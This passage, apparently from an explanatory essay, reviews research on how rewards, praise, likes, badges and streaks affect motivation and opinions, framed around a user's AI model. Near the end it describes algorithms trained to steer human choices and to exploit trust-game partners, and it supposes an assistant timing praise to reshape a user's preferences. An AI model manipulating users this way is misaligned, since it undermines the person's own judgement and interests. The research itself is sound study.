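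They also differ on controlling praise. Cameron and Pierce left it out of their analysis because they found only one or two studies of it, and they cite another meta-analysis that found no significant effect. There is too little evidence to treat the −0.44 as settled.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Researchers later repeated Deci's experiment with money, again with 24 students, and didn't find the effect. Time on the puzzles fell in both the paid and unpaid groups, and individual students varied greatly. This is weak evidence against the effect, because a study of 24 people will usually miss an effect of −0.40 even if it is real. The small sample is also a reason to put little trust in Deci's original result, so the case for the effect rests on the pooled experiments.

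*The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* (Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues, 2014) tested the praise most like an assistant's, a congratulatory message on a computer screen. In the experiment, 64 adults looked for differences between pairs of pictures. During the middle third, one group earned a euro for each correct answer, another saw the message, and a third learned only whether they were right. After the rewards stopped, the groups didn't differ significantly in how many puzzles they solved or how much fun they reported. Only the praised group did significantly better at the end than at the beginning, but its improvement wasn't significantly larger than the others'. Everyone had to attempt every puzzle, so the experiment couldn't show what people would have chosen to do. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a stock phrase from a machine has the same effect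 as praise from a person.

Therapists often reward people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, so the overjustification effect would be a serious problem in their treatment. A 2017 review by Levy, DeLeon and colleagues, *A quantitative review of overjustification effects in persons with intellectual and developmental disabilities*, found that, on average, people did an activity about as much after the rewards ended as before they began. Decreases were somewhat more likely when the person had already been doing the activity fairly often. That fits the finding about dull tasks, since a reward can only reduce an interest that someone already has.

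### Helping and civic duty

Most of these experiments used puzzles, games or drawing, and enjoying a puzzle isn't a value. A few studies come closer to testing values. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which toddlers of about 20 months watched an adult drop something or fail to reach it. The toddlers tried to help nearly 90% of the time. Some then got no response, some got a friendly thank-you and some got a cube that worked a jingling toy. When they could later help again with no reward on offer, the toddlers who had earned cubes helped less than the others, while the thank-you didn't reduce helping.

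Economists have found something similar in adults. Promberger and Marteau describe a study in which about half of the people asked would accept a nuclear waste store near their homes, but only about a quarter would when offered compensation. In another study, parents collected their children late from daycare more often after the daycare introduced a fine, and continued to do so after it was removed. The parents may have come to see lateness as something they could pay for rather than as inconsiderate.

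In these studies, people seem to have acted less on concern for others once someone rewarded them for it. None of the studies shows that they cared less about others in general. A toddler who helps less in the laboratory may still help as much as ever at home, where the researchers didn't observe them.

### How a reward can start an interest

The overjustification effect requires some existing interest in the activity. When someone has none, a reward can at least get them to try it. The stickers in the vegetable trial were tangible rewards, which often reduce interest, yet the children who earned them liked the vegetable no less than those who had tasted it without stickers. Promberger and Marteau point out that liking a food is close to what Deci meant by intrinsic motivation, and that tastes formed so early may matter for the rest of a person's life. The liking seems to have come from the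 tasting, but a child who would have refused the vegetable without a sticker might never have come to like it.

Bardach and Murayama suggest that an outside reward can get a reluctant student to start learning. As she learns more, she notices gaps in her knowledge, sees more reasons why the subject matters, and becomes better able to learn the next thing. Each of these changes makes further learning more rewarding in itself, until she no longer needs the outside reward. They warn that the reward may then get in the way. If they are right, the same reward could help a beginner but put off an enthusiast, and an assistant that never changed its rewards would eventually give the wrong ones. They present this as a framework that still needs testing, and call for more research on whether motivation from outside rewards really turns into interest in learning itself.

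The second step is the most relevant to values. Someone who comes to see more reasons why a subject matters could give those reasons as her own, so she has gained more than a pleasant habit. The reward would have changed what she cares about only by getting her to spend time on the subject. This exposure route leaves her in a better position than the other routes do, because her new interest rests on what she learned about the subject rather than on anyone's approval.

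### Which of an assistant's rewards should do what

Suppose Ruth's assistant offered her points for every hour she worked or every task she finished. She already likes her work, she would know about the points in advance, and she would have to work to get them. Interest fell most reliably under these conditions, although points that can't buy anything may matter less to her than money or a trophy. Marks out of five should be worse, because on most days she would get less than the maximum. Either scheme might keep her at her desk while it lasted and leave her less keen on the work when it ended. She would then have worked late for the points without coming to value the work more.

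A specific, unprompted remark about something she did well should have the opposite effect. If the assistant told her that her summary had made a confusing contract easy to follow, she would learn something about her own ability without feeling pushed. The same remark would be riskier if the assistant added that it expected another summary tomorrow. Points or praise could do little damage to her interest in a dull task such as filing expenses, because she would have little to begin with, and a reward might keep her at it long enough to find out whether she liked any of it.

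Her actual assistant is harder to classify. It praises her in detail, which should be informational, but it does so every evening. Deci and colleagues note that people usually don't expect praise, and suggest that this may be one reason it seldom does harm. But Ruth has come to expect hers, and after a few months she may be finishing tasks partly to hear about them at nine o'clock, which is much closer to drawing for a certificate. And if the assistant congratulates her on every good day, she can infer that a day wasn't good when it only lists her tasks.

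## Can approval alone change a person's opinions?

Praise may make Ruth keener to write reports without changing how much she thinks they should matter. If her values had changed, she would also answer differently if asked whether a promotion was worth losing her evenings. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether approval can change the opinions people express, and whether they then believe what they said.

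### Agreement in conversation

In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (Verplanck, 1955), 17 psychology students secretly experimented on 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, during half-hour conversations. For the first ten minutes, the student only counted the other person's statements and noted which were opinions, defined as statements that began with "I think", "I believe" or something similar. For the next ten, the student agreed with or paraphrased every opinion. In the last ten, the student disagreed with each opinion or stopped responding. For seven of the 24 people, the order was instead agreement, silence, agreement, to check that opinions don't simply become more common as a conversation goes on.

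In the 17 conversations that began without approval, opinions typically made up 32% of statements at first, 56% while the student was approving of them, and 33% after the approval stopped. For all 24 people, opinions made up a larger share of statements during the approval, and for 21 of them the share fell when it ended. They didn't make more statements overall.

The students knew what result Verplanck expected and did the counting themselves, so they may have been readier to count a remark as an opinion when opinions were supposed to become more frequent. Verplanck doubted this, partly because some of the students had been openly sceptical. But in *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior*, he describes a similar experiment that had gone badly in one of his classes. Students tried to repeat a well-known result in which people said more plural nouns when the experimenter smiled or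 said "Mmmm" or "Good" after each one, and most of the students failed with everyone they tested.

Even if Verplanck's effect is real, approval changed how often people offered opinions, not which opinions they held. The students agreed with whatever they heard, on subjects from Marxism to Liberace, so nobody had a reason to switch sides. The effect also largely disappeared within ten minutes after the approval stopped. Verplanck adds that few of the conversations were about anything the speaker cared about deeply, and suggests that the results might otherwise have been different.

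Testing whether approval can move opinions in a particular direction requires approving of answers on only one side of an issue, as Hildum and Brown did in 1956 in telephone interviews with students. When interviewers said "good" after answers on one side, the students gave more answers on that side, but "mm-hmm" had no such effect. However, the students gave these answers during the same call as the approval, so they may just have been saying what the interviewer seemed to want to hear.

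### Did people notice, and did they mean it?

Psychologists disagreed about how to explain such results. Some thought that approval strengthens whatever answer came before it, whether or not the person notices, much as a food pellet strengthens lever-pressing in a rat. Others thought that people work out which answers earn approval and then give those answers. This would be compliance in Kelman's sense, and the interview might not have changed their opinions at all.

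Much of the argument was about whether participants had noticed that approval depended on what they said. None of the people in Verplanck's conversations showed any sign of realising this, though some got annoyed when the agreement stopped. When Verplanck described the experiment to someone in casual conversation, the listener tried it on him, and it worked without his noticing. Still, some participants could have noticed without mentioning it.

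Asking them is also imperfect. Page (1969) discusses experiments on a related technique, in which researchers tried to change how pleasant people found certain words by pairing them with other words. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to write down what they thought the purpose was, and excluded anyone who mentioned the pairing. This removes only the people who noticed and were willing to say so. The behaviourist paper *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants*, however, complains that researchers who insisted on awareness had said very little about how it could affect behaviour.

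Whether people meant what they said matters more here than whether they noticed the interviewer's influence. Someone who sees that the interviewer likes one answer might think it over and come to agree, while someone who drifts into pleasing the interviewer without noticing might go back to their old opinion as soon as they hang up. Asking the question again later, when the interviewer isn't there to approve, is therefore more useful than asking whether they noticed.

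The social psychologist Chester Insko changed students' opinions with approval alone in 1965. His interviewers telephoned students at the University of Hawaii and asked their views on a proposed "Aloha Springtime Festival". They praised some students for answers in favour of the festival and others for answers against it. A week later, the students filled in a paper survey in a quite different setting, and their opinions of the festival still differed according to which answers the interviewers had praised.

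The answers on the form a week later are better evidence of a changed opinion than anything that happened during the calls, because students who had only been humouring an interviewer had little reason to keep it up. However, some may have remembered what they said on the telephone and wanted to be consistent, and a week is short. The effect carried over to a new setting, but only for the same question about the same festival. In Schwartz's terms, an opinion about one festival is an attitude, not a value. The students had also probably given the festival little thought before the call, and a barely formed opinion should be easier to change than their view of how much friendship matters.

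Insko and Robert Cialdini later proposed that "good" changes people's opinions because they learn from it what the interviewer thinks. If they like the interviewer, they move towards that view. Ostrom and Goldstein (1970), in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others’ attitudes*, tested the first step, that people infer the interviewer's view from "good", with 90 women at Ohio State University. Each woman was interviewed about pay television by a man who seemed to be another participant but worked for the experimenters. A faked questionnaire showed her that he resembled her in most respects, so that she would like him. For a third of the women, it also showed that he strongly favoured pay television, and for another third that he strongly opposed it. The rest saw nothing about his view. He then said "good" after either her favourable or her unfavourable answers.

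In all three groups, women thought the interviewer was more favourable to pay television if he had praised favourable answers than if he had praised unfavourable ones, even when they had already seen his view in writing. If Insko and Cialdini are also right about the second step, approval works partly as persuasion. The effect can then be real even if people notice which answers earn approval, because that is how they learn what the other person thinks. The change in opinion would also depend on the relationship, as in Kelman's identification, and might weaken if the person stopped liking or thinking about the interviewer.

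Researchers can also separate compliance from belief without a long delay. In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall describe convincing people that a machine could measure the direction and strength of their feelings, then asking them to predict what it would show. They assumed that nobody wants a machine to contradict them, so someone who had only pretended to like the festival would have a reason to admit it.

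### Likes as social rewards

People on social media can receive approval from hundreds of others for years, while an interviewer can say "good" for only a few minutes. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, asked whether people respond to likes on their posts as animals respond to food in a laboratory. A rat presses a lever faster when it gets more food per minute, because it misses more food each time it pauses. If likes work the same way, people should post again sooner when their posts have been getting more likes.

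Their model treats each post as a decision about how long to wait. After post number $t$, the user compares what they got with what they expected:

$$\delta_t = R_t - \frac{C}{\tau_t} - \bar{R}_t\,\tau_t$$

$R_t$ is the number of likes, $\tau_t$ is the wait before the post, and $C$ is how much effort posting costs that user. $\bar{R}_t$ is the average rate of reward the user has come to expect. The term $C/\tau_t$ makes it costly to post in quick succession, and $\bar{R}_t\tau_t$ is the reward the user missed by waiting. If the user waited longer than last time and the result $\delta_t$ was negative, the model shortens the next wait. It also updates the expected rate:

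$$\bar{R}_{t+1} = \bar{R}_t + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how much one post changes what the user expects.

Lindström and colleagues first fitted the model to existing records of 851,946 Instagram posts by 2,039 people and 190,721 posts by 2,127 members of forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On Instagram, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of users. People there waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when the rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. These records can't rule out other causes. For example, a gardener may both post more often and get more likes when their roses are in flower.

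They then ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute online session. Participants thought the likes came from other people, but the experimenters set the number, giving each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Because the experimenters set the number of likes, the likes must have caused the difference here.

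Both parts support the weak claim, since posting followed the likes while they lasted. They aren't evidence for or against the strong claim, because Lindström and colleagues studied when people posted, not what they posted. Somebody who shares photographs of their garden more often hasn't necessarily come to care more about gardening, or about being liked.

Later studies have found differences between people. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024) found that adolescents on Instagram had a higher learning rate than adults, so each post changed their expectations more. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, extended the model to Twitter. They compared seven explanations for the timing of posts by 1,138 users, then repeated the analysis on another 1,558, following a plan they had published beforehand.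 In both samples, the best explanation combined learning from likes with habit, which in their model means posting at about the same pace regardless of likes. The people who posted most were also the most habitual, so if a heavy user keeps posting after the likes stop, habit alone may explain it, as with Bouton's rats.

### Learning to express outrage

What people post about is closer to their values than how often they post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied posts that express moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program on 26,000 labelled examples to recognise such posts. It was right about 75% of the time, and its labels matched those of trained human raters about as well as the raters' labels matched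 each other.

In the observational part, Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. One group had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the other about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane. The researchers tested whether likes and shares for outraged tweets on one day predicted more outrage the next, after accounting for how much the user tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week, and how much feedback their other tweets received.

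People expressed more outrage after getting likes and shares for it, but the effect was small. Someone who usually got five likes and shares per tweet, and then got ten for an outraged one, would be expected to express 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users may have made their largest adjustments earlier, but the data can't confirm it.

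Users whose networks were more politically extreme also expressed more outrage, even after allowing for their own politics, and responded less to feedback. They may have learned what was normal from the posts around them and so relied less on likes. But people who are already outraged may choose to follow more extreme accounts, and the observational data can't separate the two explanations.

Two experiments with 120 people each tested cause and effect. Participants joined a pretend social network and read 12 real tweets, supposedly from its members. Half the participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. Participants then chose 30 times between sharing an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each shared tweet received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes for all participants.

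On the first choice, before any likes, the odds that people with the outraged feed would pick the outraged tweet were nearly five to one, while people with the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet. As the likes came in, both groups chose outraged tweets more often, and the neutral-feed group responded more strongly to the likes. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for people with the neutral feed, and that group learned to choose neutral tweets instead.

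This shows that likes can teach people which posts will do well. It is poor evidence that likes change what people believe, because Brady and colleagues told participants to get as many likes as possible and offered a bonus for doing so. Even a participant with no strong feelings about immigration policy would have had reason to share the angrier tweet about it. The second experiment makes this clearer, because participants also learned to share calm tweets when those got more likes.

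Neither the Twitter data nor the experiments can show any of the three signs of a changed value. Brady and colleagues measured the effect while users were still receiving likes, and they didn't check whether users became angrier away from Twitter or ask them why they posted. They say their conclusions are about expressing outrage, not feeling it. They suggest that repeated approval could make moderate users less moderate over time, but testing that would require tracking users' political views alongside the likes they receive.

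Direct evidence also shows that posts can be a poor guide to feelings. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular messages, and asked other people to judge the same messages. Readers consistently thought the writers were more outraged than the writers said they had been.

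People who express more outrage than they feel could still affect other people's convictions. If readers judge what is normal by what they see in their network, and overestimate how angry everyone is, some may conclude that they should be angrier too. Likes would then have helped change the values of people who never received them. This is a guess, though. The experiments, which used a 12-tweet feed, showed only that people copy such a norm when they want a new network's approval.

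## What have points, badges and streaks done to app users?

Likes depend on other people, but designers can also build an app to give out rewards itself. Language apps count how many days in a row someone has practised, and fitness apps award trophies for walking. Designers call this gamification, which means adding features from games to other products. Like Ruth's assistant, these apps often give rewards daily and for years.

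People who discuss gamification often conflate three effects of points, badges and streaks. Users may use the app more, they may redirect their effort towards whatever raises their score, or they may come to care about something they didn't care about before. Only the third effect would support the claim that these rewards change what users value, and few studies have looked for it.

### How the rewards work

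Users earn many badges by reaching a threshold. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, gives its Civic Duty badge to anyone who has voted 300 times on the quality of questions or answers. Users can see how many votes they still need. After the 300th, the badge gives them no further reason to vote.

Users can lose a streak they have built up. *The ABC of digital health* (2026), a framework for designing health apps, gives the example of Headspace, a meditation app that resets its count of consecutive days to zero if the user skips one. The longer the streak, the more the user loses by missing a day. A leaderboard ranks users against each other, so a user can drop in rank without doing any less than before.

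Points that users can exchange for something are much like the tokens on Ayllon and Azrin's ward. Many apps combine them with points that have no use outside the app. *When Gamification Pays Off—and When It Doesn’t*, a May 2026 summary by Ugurlu and Soykoth, describes a study by Jens Paschmann and colleagues of 18,952 users of one such app. Users answered survey questions for the company's clients to earn coins, which they could swap for vouchers. Client surveys arrived only occasionally, so the company added "fun questions" that earned users experience points and higher levels.

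The game rewards increased use beyond what the coins achieved. People became more active on both kinds of question as they got close to either kind of reward, and slowed down once they had it. The slowdown was sharper and lasted longer when they earned both rewards at about the same time. When users became absorbed in the game, their extra play led to a smaller increase in survey work, which was how the company made money. Paschmann and colleagues advise companies to point users towards the next reward as soon as they earn one. If an app did this, there would be few chances to see how its users behave when no reward is near.

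### Badges on Stack Overflow

*Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) used Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to December 2010 to compare what people did before and after winning a badge. It studied two voting badges, Civic Duty and the harder Electorate, which requires 600 votes on questions. As people approached each badge, they voted substantially more and kept up most of their other activity, so they did more on the site overall. Once they had won it, their voting almost immediately fell back to near its earlier level.

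They also redirected their effort. As people got close to the Electorate badge, they cast fewer votes on answers, which didn't count towards the 600 needed to earn it. Their votes on questions were significantly more positive before they won the badge than afterwards, so some of those votes may have had more to do with the badge than with the question.

Anderson and colleagues explain this with a model in which each user has a preferred mix of activities, $p$, including time spent away from the site. The user can choose a different mix, $x$, to reach a badge sooner. If $a$ is the record of what they have done so far, the value of their position is:

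$$U(a) = \sum_b I_b(a)\,V_b + \theta \sum_i x_i\,U(a+e_i) - g(x,p)$$

The first term adds up the value $V_b$ of every badge users already hold, with $I_b(a)$ equal to one for those badges and zero for the rest. The second is the value they can expect after their next action, where $x_i$ is the chance that they choose action $i$, $e_i$ adds that action to their record, and $\theta$ is the chance that they stay on the site long enough to take it. The last term, $g(x,p)$, is the penalty for departing from $p$, what they would rather be doing. Users will depart further from $p$ for a badge they are close to winning. Once they have won every badge, they have no reason to depart from $p$ and return to it.

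The model also suggests where a designer should set the threshold. In one simulation, a user who would take an action only about five times without a badge before leaving the site took it the most times when the badge required 75. But $p$ never changes in this model. Like $\lambda_0$ in the formula from Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, it represents what the person wanted before anyone offered a reward. Because $p$ is fixed, the model rules out the strong claim by assumption, though it can describe the weak claim in detail.

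The averages hide large differences between users. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) followed 6,916 people who won the Electorate badge between 2017 and 2019, covering the five weeks before and after each person won it. About 21% voted far more as they got closer to earning the badge. Around 42% didn't change their behaviour, and the rest fell in between.

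Part of the apparent rise before a badge is a statistical illusion. Suppose someone casts ten votes on half of all days and none on the others, for an average of five. They can pass the threshold only on a day when they vote, so they will always have cast ten votes on the day they win. Hoernle and colleagues proved that, for a high threshold and a user whose habits never change, the expected number on the winning day is

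$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the user's daily average and $\sigma^2$ is the variance, a measure of how much the daily number varies. Here that gives $5 + 25/5 = 10$. Anyone who lines up users' records by the day they won will see a jump, even if nobody cared about the badge.

The users who did respond strongly almost stopped voting once they had won the badge, a bigger drop than Anderson and colleagues reported. Anderson and colleagues' study included only people who were active for at least 60 days both before and after winning the badge, which could have left out those who quit. The badge might have weakened users' existing interest in voting (an overjustification effect), or they may never have had much interest. Hoernle and colleagues' model can't test whether a badge ever leaves someone keener, because it allows the badge to raise activity only until the user wins it.

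### GitHub without its streak counters

On 19 May 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, removed two counters from its users' profiles without warning. The counters had shown each user's current and longest streaks of daily contributions. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the removal, which is much like switching off Ruth's assistant to see what she does.

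After the streak counters were removed, many developers abandoned long streaks, and new long streaks became rarer. Among streaks that lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 passed 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017. No developers kept the counters to serve as a comparison group, so something else that changed during the year may explain part of the fall. But streaks also dropped right after the removal, which a slow trend would not easily explain.

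The counters seem to have led some developers to contribute just to keep their streaks going. Before the change, developers on streaks of 60 days or more made only one contribution on 36% of days, and on over 40% of days towards the end of a streak. Afterwards, the overall figure fell to 32%. Moldon and colleagues didn't measure quality, but they doubt that a single contribution made to keep a streak alive was usually good work.

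The evidence that the counters made people work at weekends is weaker. Among developers with streaks of at least 20 days, the weekend share of contributions fell only from 24.3% to 24.0% after the counters were removed. When the researchers repeated their test with invented removal dates, they found no drop as large for any earlier date, but they did for some dates that autumn.

Not everyone depended on the counter. More than 1,600 of the developers had signed up to projects that challenged them to code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up as soon as GitHub removed the counters, but others carried on and stopped almost exactly at day 100, so they were still working towards a number, the one set by the challenge. Developers whose streaks had already passed 200 days didn't change straight away either. They may have had a strong habit or reasons of their own, and some of the reward remained because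 GitHub still displayed a coloured calendar of their activity.

### The cost of keeping count

Even without a badge, a count can make an activity less enjoyable. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments on this by Jordan Etkin of Duke University. In the first, 105 students coloured in shapes for ten minutes. Those who were told how many shapes they had coloured did more of them, but coloured less creatively and enjoyed it less.

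In another study, 95 students carried a pedometer for a day. One group could choose whether to wear one, and all but four did. The other group wore one with its display taped over, supposedly to test whether it was comfortable. Students who could see their steps walked further but enjoyed walking less, even though they had chosen to wear the pedometer. In a follow-up with 100 people, those who could see their steps were also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

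Counting also affected what people did next. In an experiment with 236 people, those who saw a page count while they read for eight minutes went on to read less in the two minutes after it disappeared. Remembering an eight-digit number while reading didn't make the reading less enjoyable, so distraction alone doesn't explain why counting did.

When Etkin told people that reading was useful and educational, however, counting pages did no harm. This fits the earlier finding that rewards mostly reduce interest in things people do for pleasure. Ruth's assistant may do little damage by counting her finished tasks, which she already thinks of as work. If it started counting dinners with friends to restore balance, the dinners might begin to feel like work too. But Etkin's experiments lasted between a few minutes and a day, so we can't tell from them whether people get used to having their activities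 counted.

### Exercise, learning and what lasted

The best evidence for gamification comes from trials of exercise programmes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Gamification on Physical Activity*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that gamified programmes added about 1,400 steps a day. Between 12 and 24 weeks after the programmes ended, the remaining effect on physical activity was small ($g$ = 0.09, interpreted like Cohen's $d$) and could have been due to chance. In a second analysis, which checked how much the result depended on particular studies, the effect was 0.15 and statistically significant.

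In another meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Mobile Health–Based Gamification Interventions for Improving Physical Activity*, people with cardiovascular disease walked about 700 extra steps a day in gamified programmes. A modest effect remained an average of two and a half months after the programmes ended ($g$ = 0.20), but few trials have followed people for longer than six months.

Adding money can change how well these games work. In a trial with American veterans, *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, a game with support from family or friends added about 1,200 steps a day when participants also stood to lose money. Without the money, it made no significant difference. After the programme, the advantage of the group with money at stake shrank to 564 steps and was no longer significant. *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures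 on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults* tested points that people could exchange for cash. Users normally earned ten cents for 10,000 steps. The researchers paid some users 20 times as much for two weeks, but the effect had disappeared two weeks after the higher rate ended.

A French trial found the reverse pattern. Mazéas, Chalabaev and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a Digital Health Physical Activity Program Integrating Gamification*, assigned 50 patients with obesity or type 2 diabetes either to a hospital exercise programme or to one that combined an app's team games with online coaching. The app group gained 1,085 more steps a day than the hospital group during the three-month programme and 1,775 more during the six months after it. The trial was small, and some of the researchers had ties to the company behind the app. App users also exercised in small groups while hospital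 patients exercised alone, so the games may not explain the difference. Patients who made friends to walk with could keep that benefit after the points stopped.

Competition may increase activity while making it less enjoyable. In a year-long diabetes trial, *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification*, patients who competed with each other gained 606 more steps a day than the comparison group, and those with a supporter gained 503 more. Patients who collaborated had no significant gain. *The ABC of digital health* cites a 2015 classroom study by Hanus and Fox as evidence that leaderboards and similar features lower intrinsic motivation and satisfaction over time. Moldon and colleagues, however, cite a study of students as an example of gamification improving education. The exercise trials mostly counted steps, so a patient who walked further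 each month but came to dislike walking would have counted as a success.

### Did users' aims change?

Counts of steps, votes and contributions can't show why people acted. Hoernle and colleagues asked 70 active Stack Overflow users for their reasons. About 87% said they took part to increase their own knowledge, 69% to contribute to the community, half to raise their reputation score and 24% to earn badges. The researchers asked only once, so the answers can't show whether the rewards had changed anyone's reasons. Some users may also have been reluctant to admit that they took part for the badges.

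In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) came closest to measuring a change in what users aim for. In seven experiments, they varied how an app recorded people's behaviour while keeping the behaviour the same. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes one in which everyone did four strength exercises in a row, but some were told that the app hadn't logged the last one. Although both groups knew they had done all four, 66% of people with an unbroken streak chose another strength exercise next, compared with 58% of those with a broken streak.

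Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping the streak had become a goal in itself, separate from getting fit or learning a language. Breaking a streak discouraged people more if they blamed themselves, and less if they could repair it. Almost half were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to save or restore a streak.

So a counter can give people an aim they didn't have before. That aim is much narrower than a value, because it applies only to the activity the app logs and makes no sense without the log. It may also weaken the aim that brought them to the app. In interviews for *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement with Digital Mental Health* (2025), one participant described losing a streak and feeling that they might as well give up altogether. Someone who cared only about their mental health would have no reason to stop because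 of one missed day. The count would permanently replace the original aim, as in Nguyen's value capture, only if the person kept judging themselves by it, and the streak experiments were too short to show that.

Scoring how people eat could affect something they care about deeply. In June 2026, ABC News' *Nutrition apps can help build healthy habits* reported on apps such as MyFitnessPal and Noom, which set calorie targets and reward users with trophies and streaks. Isabella Anderberg, a psychologist who studies digital dieting, said that users who already see thinness as an ideal are more likely to misuse the apps, and that their tracking can become obsessive. Courtney Simpson, who treats eating disorders, said some apps let people set targets too low for any adult. The rewards then keep bringing users back to a goal they can't meet, and the shame of failing may contribute to binge eating.

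Other users find the apps helpful. Angela Drury has tracked her food for more than ten years. She said a badge for a logging streak gives her a small boost, but a reminder that she hadn't entered her lunch felt like a scolding. In cognitive evaluation theory's terms, the reminder was controlling. Anderberg also reported that health professionals find the apps useful for planning meals with patients who have diabetes or heart disease.

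Research on the risk can't yet separate cause from effect. Eikey (2021), in *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, interviewed 24 women with eating disorders, who said the apps made their symptoms worse, partly by fixing their attention on numbers. Their accounts are good evidence of what happened to them, but can't show how common it is. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, a systematic review, includes a study in which people who tracked more at one point in the day restricted their eating more later that day, but not on later days. In another study in the review, people who used calorie-tracking apps restricted their eating more than others, but there was almost no link between using the apps and concern about weight and shape, which is closer to an aim than anything the exercise trials counted.

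## How much does tailoring rewards to the individual add?

Stack Overflow sets the same badge thresholds for everyone, and GitHub counted everyone's streaks the same way. An AI assistant could time its praise to suit one person and keep adjusting the timing as that person responds. To measure what this adds, researchers have to compare tailored rewards with similar untailored ones. They have done so in a very simple game and, less cleanly, in trials with people trying to exercise more.

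### How timing alone can create a preference

In the game, a player chooses between two buttons 100 times. Each button carries a small reward on 25 of the 100 turns, so neither is better overall. The player gets a reward only by choosing the button that carries it on that turn, and never learns whether the other button carried a reward.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, challenged other researchers to make people prefer one of the buttons anyway, just by deciding which turns carry the rewards. They compare the task to scheduling a seminar's guest speakers so that students keep coming all year, when the organiser knows which speakers are interesting. An organiser who relies on psychological rules of thumb, such as making a good first impression, is practising what the economist Richard Thaler called choice architecture. Dan and Loewenstein call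 it choice engineering when the organiser uses a mathematical model of how people choose. There are about $6 \times 10^{46}$ ways to place the rewards, too many to try out on people, but a designer with a model can search them by computer.

One popular model, Q-learning, assumes that the player keeps a score, $Q$, for each button. After every turn, the player updates the score of the button they chose:

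$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

$r$ is 1 if the button gave a reward and 0 if it didn't. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves $Q$, as in Lindström and colleagues' model of likes. $Q$ estimates how often the button gives a reward. Researchers call it the option's value, but it doesn't measure what a person cares about.

Another formula turns the scores into choices. *Distinct roles of striatal direct and indirect pathways in value-based decision making*, a study of animals, gives the chance of choosing one of two options in this form:

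$$P_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q_A - Q_B)}}$$

The higher $\beta$ is, the more closely the player follows the scores. Suppose both scores start at 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 5. The table shows five turns for one player.

| Turn | Button carrying a reward | Player's choice | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | A | A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | A | A | 0.68 | 0.40 |
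| 4 | B | A | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 5 | B | A | 0.44 | 0.40 |

By the end, the designer has put two rewards on each button. The player found both of A's and neither of B's, so A still has the higher score. The player's chance of choosing A falls from about 80% after turn 3 to about 54% after turn 5, so the designer would need to put another reward on A soon. B's score can't recover in the meantime, because the player updates it only by choosing B.

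The plan would have gone wrong if the player had tried B on turn 4 and found the reward there. A designer who fixes the schedule in advance has to accept that risk. An algorithm that receives each choice as it happens can wait until the player has settled on A before putting rewards on B. An assistant could treat Ruth similarly by offering to celebrate dinners with friends mainly in weeks when she was too busy to have any.

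### Algorithms against human players

Real people may not follow the Q-learning rule, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had already played the game. This network served as an artificial player, and they trained a second program, the adversary, to place its rewards. The adversary earned credit whenever the artificial player chose the target button. It became good at producing that choice over a very large number of practice games, far more than human volunteers would have played.

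Finally, Dezfouli and colleagues let the adversary place the rewards for 157 real people. The participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if nothing favoured either button. The artificial player had chosen it 76% of the time, so the model had captured much, but not all, of how people choose.

The same method worked in a game closer to a relationship. Over ten rounds, a person decided how much money to hand to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner could return any share of it. The partner was again an adversary. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to even out the two players' earnings. Each version came closer to its goal than a partner that made random repayments, so what the person earned depended on the goal the designers had set. The money-maximising version began by returning a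 lot, which encouraged people to hand over more, and then kept an increasing share.

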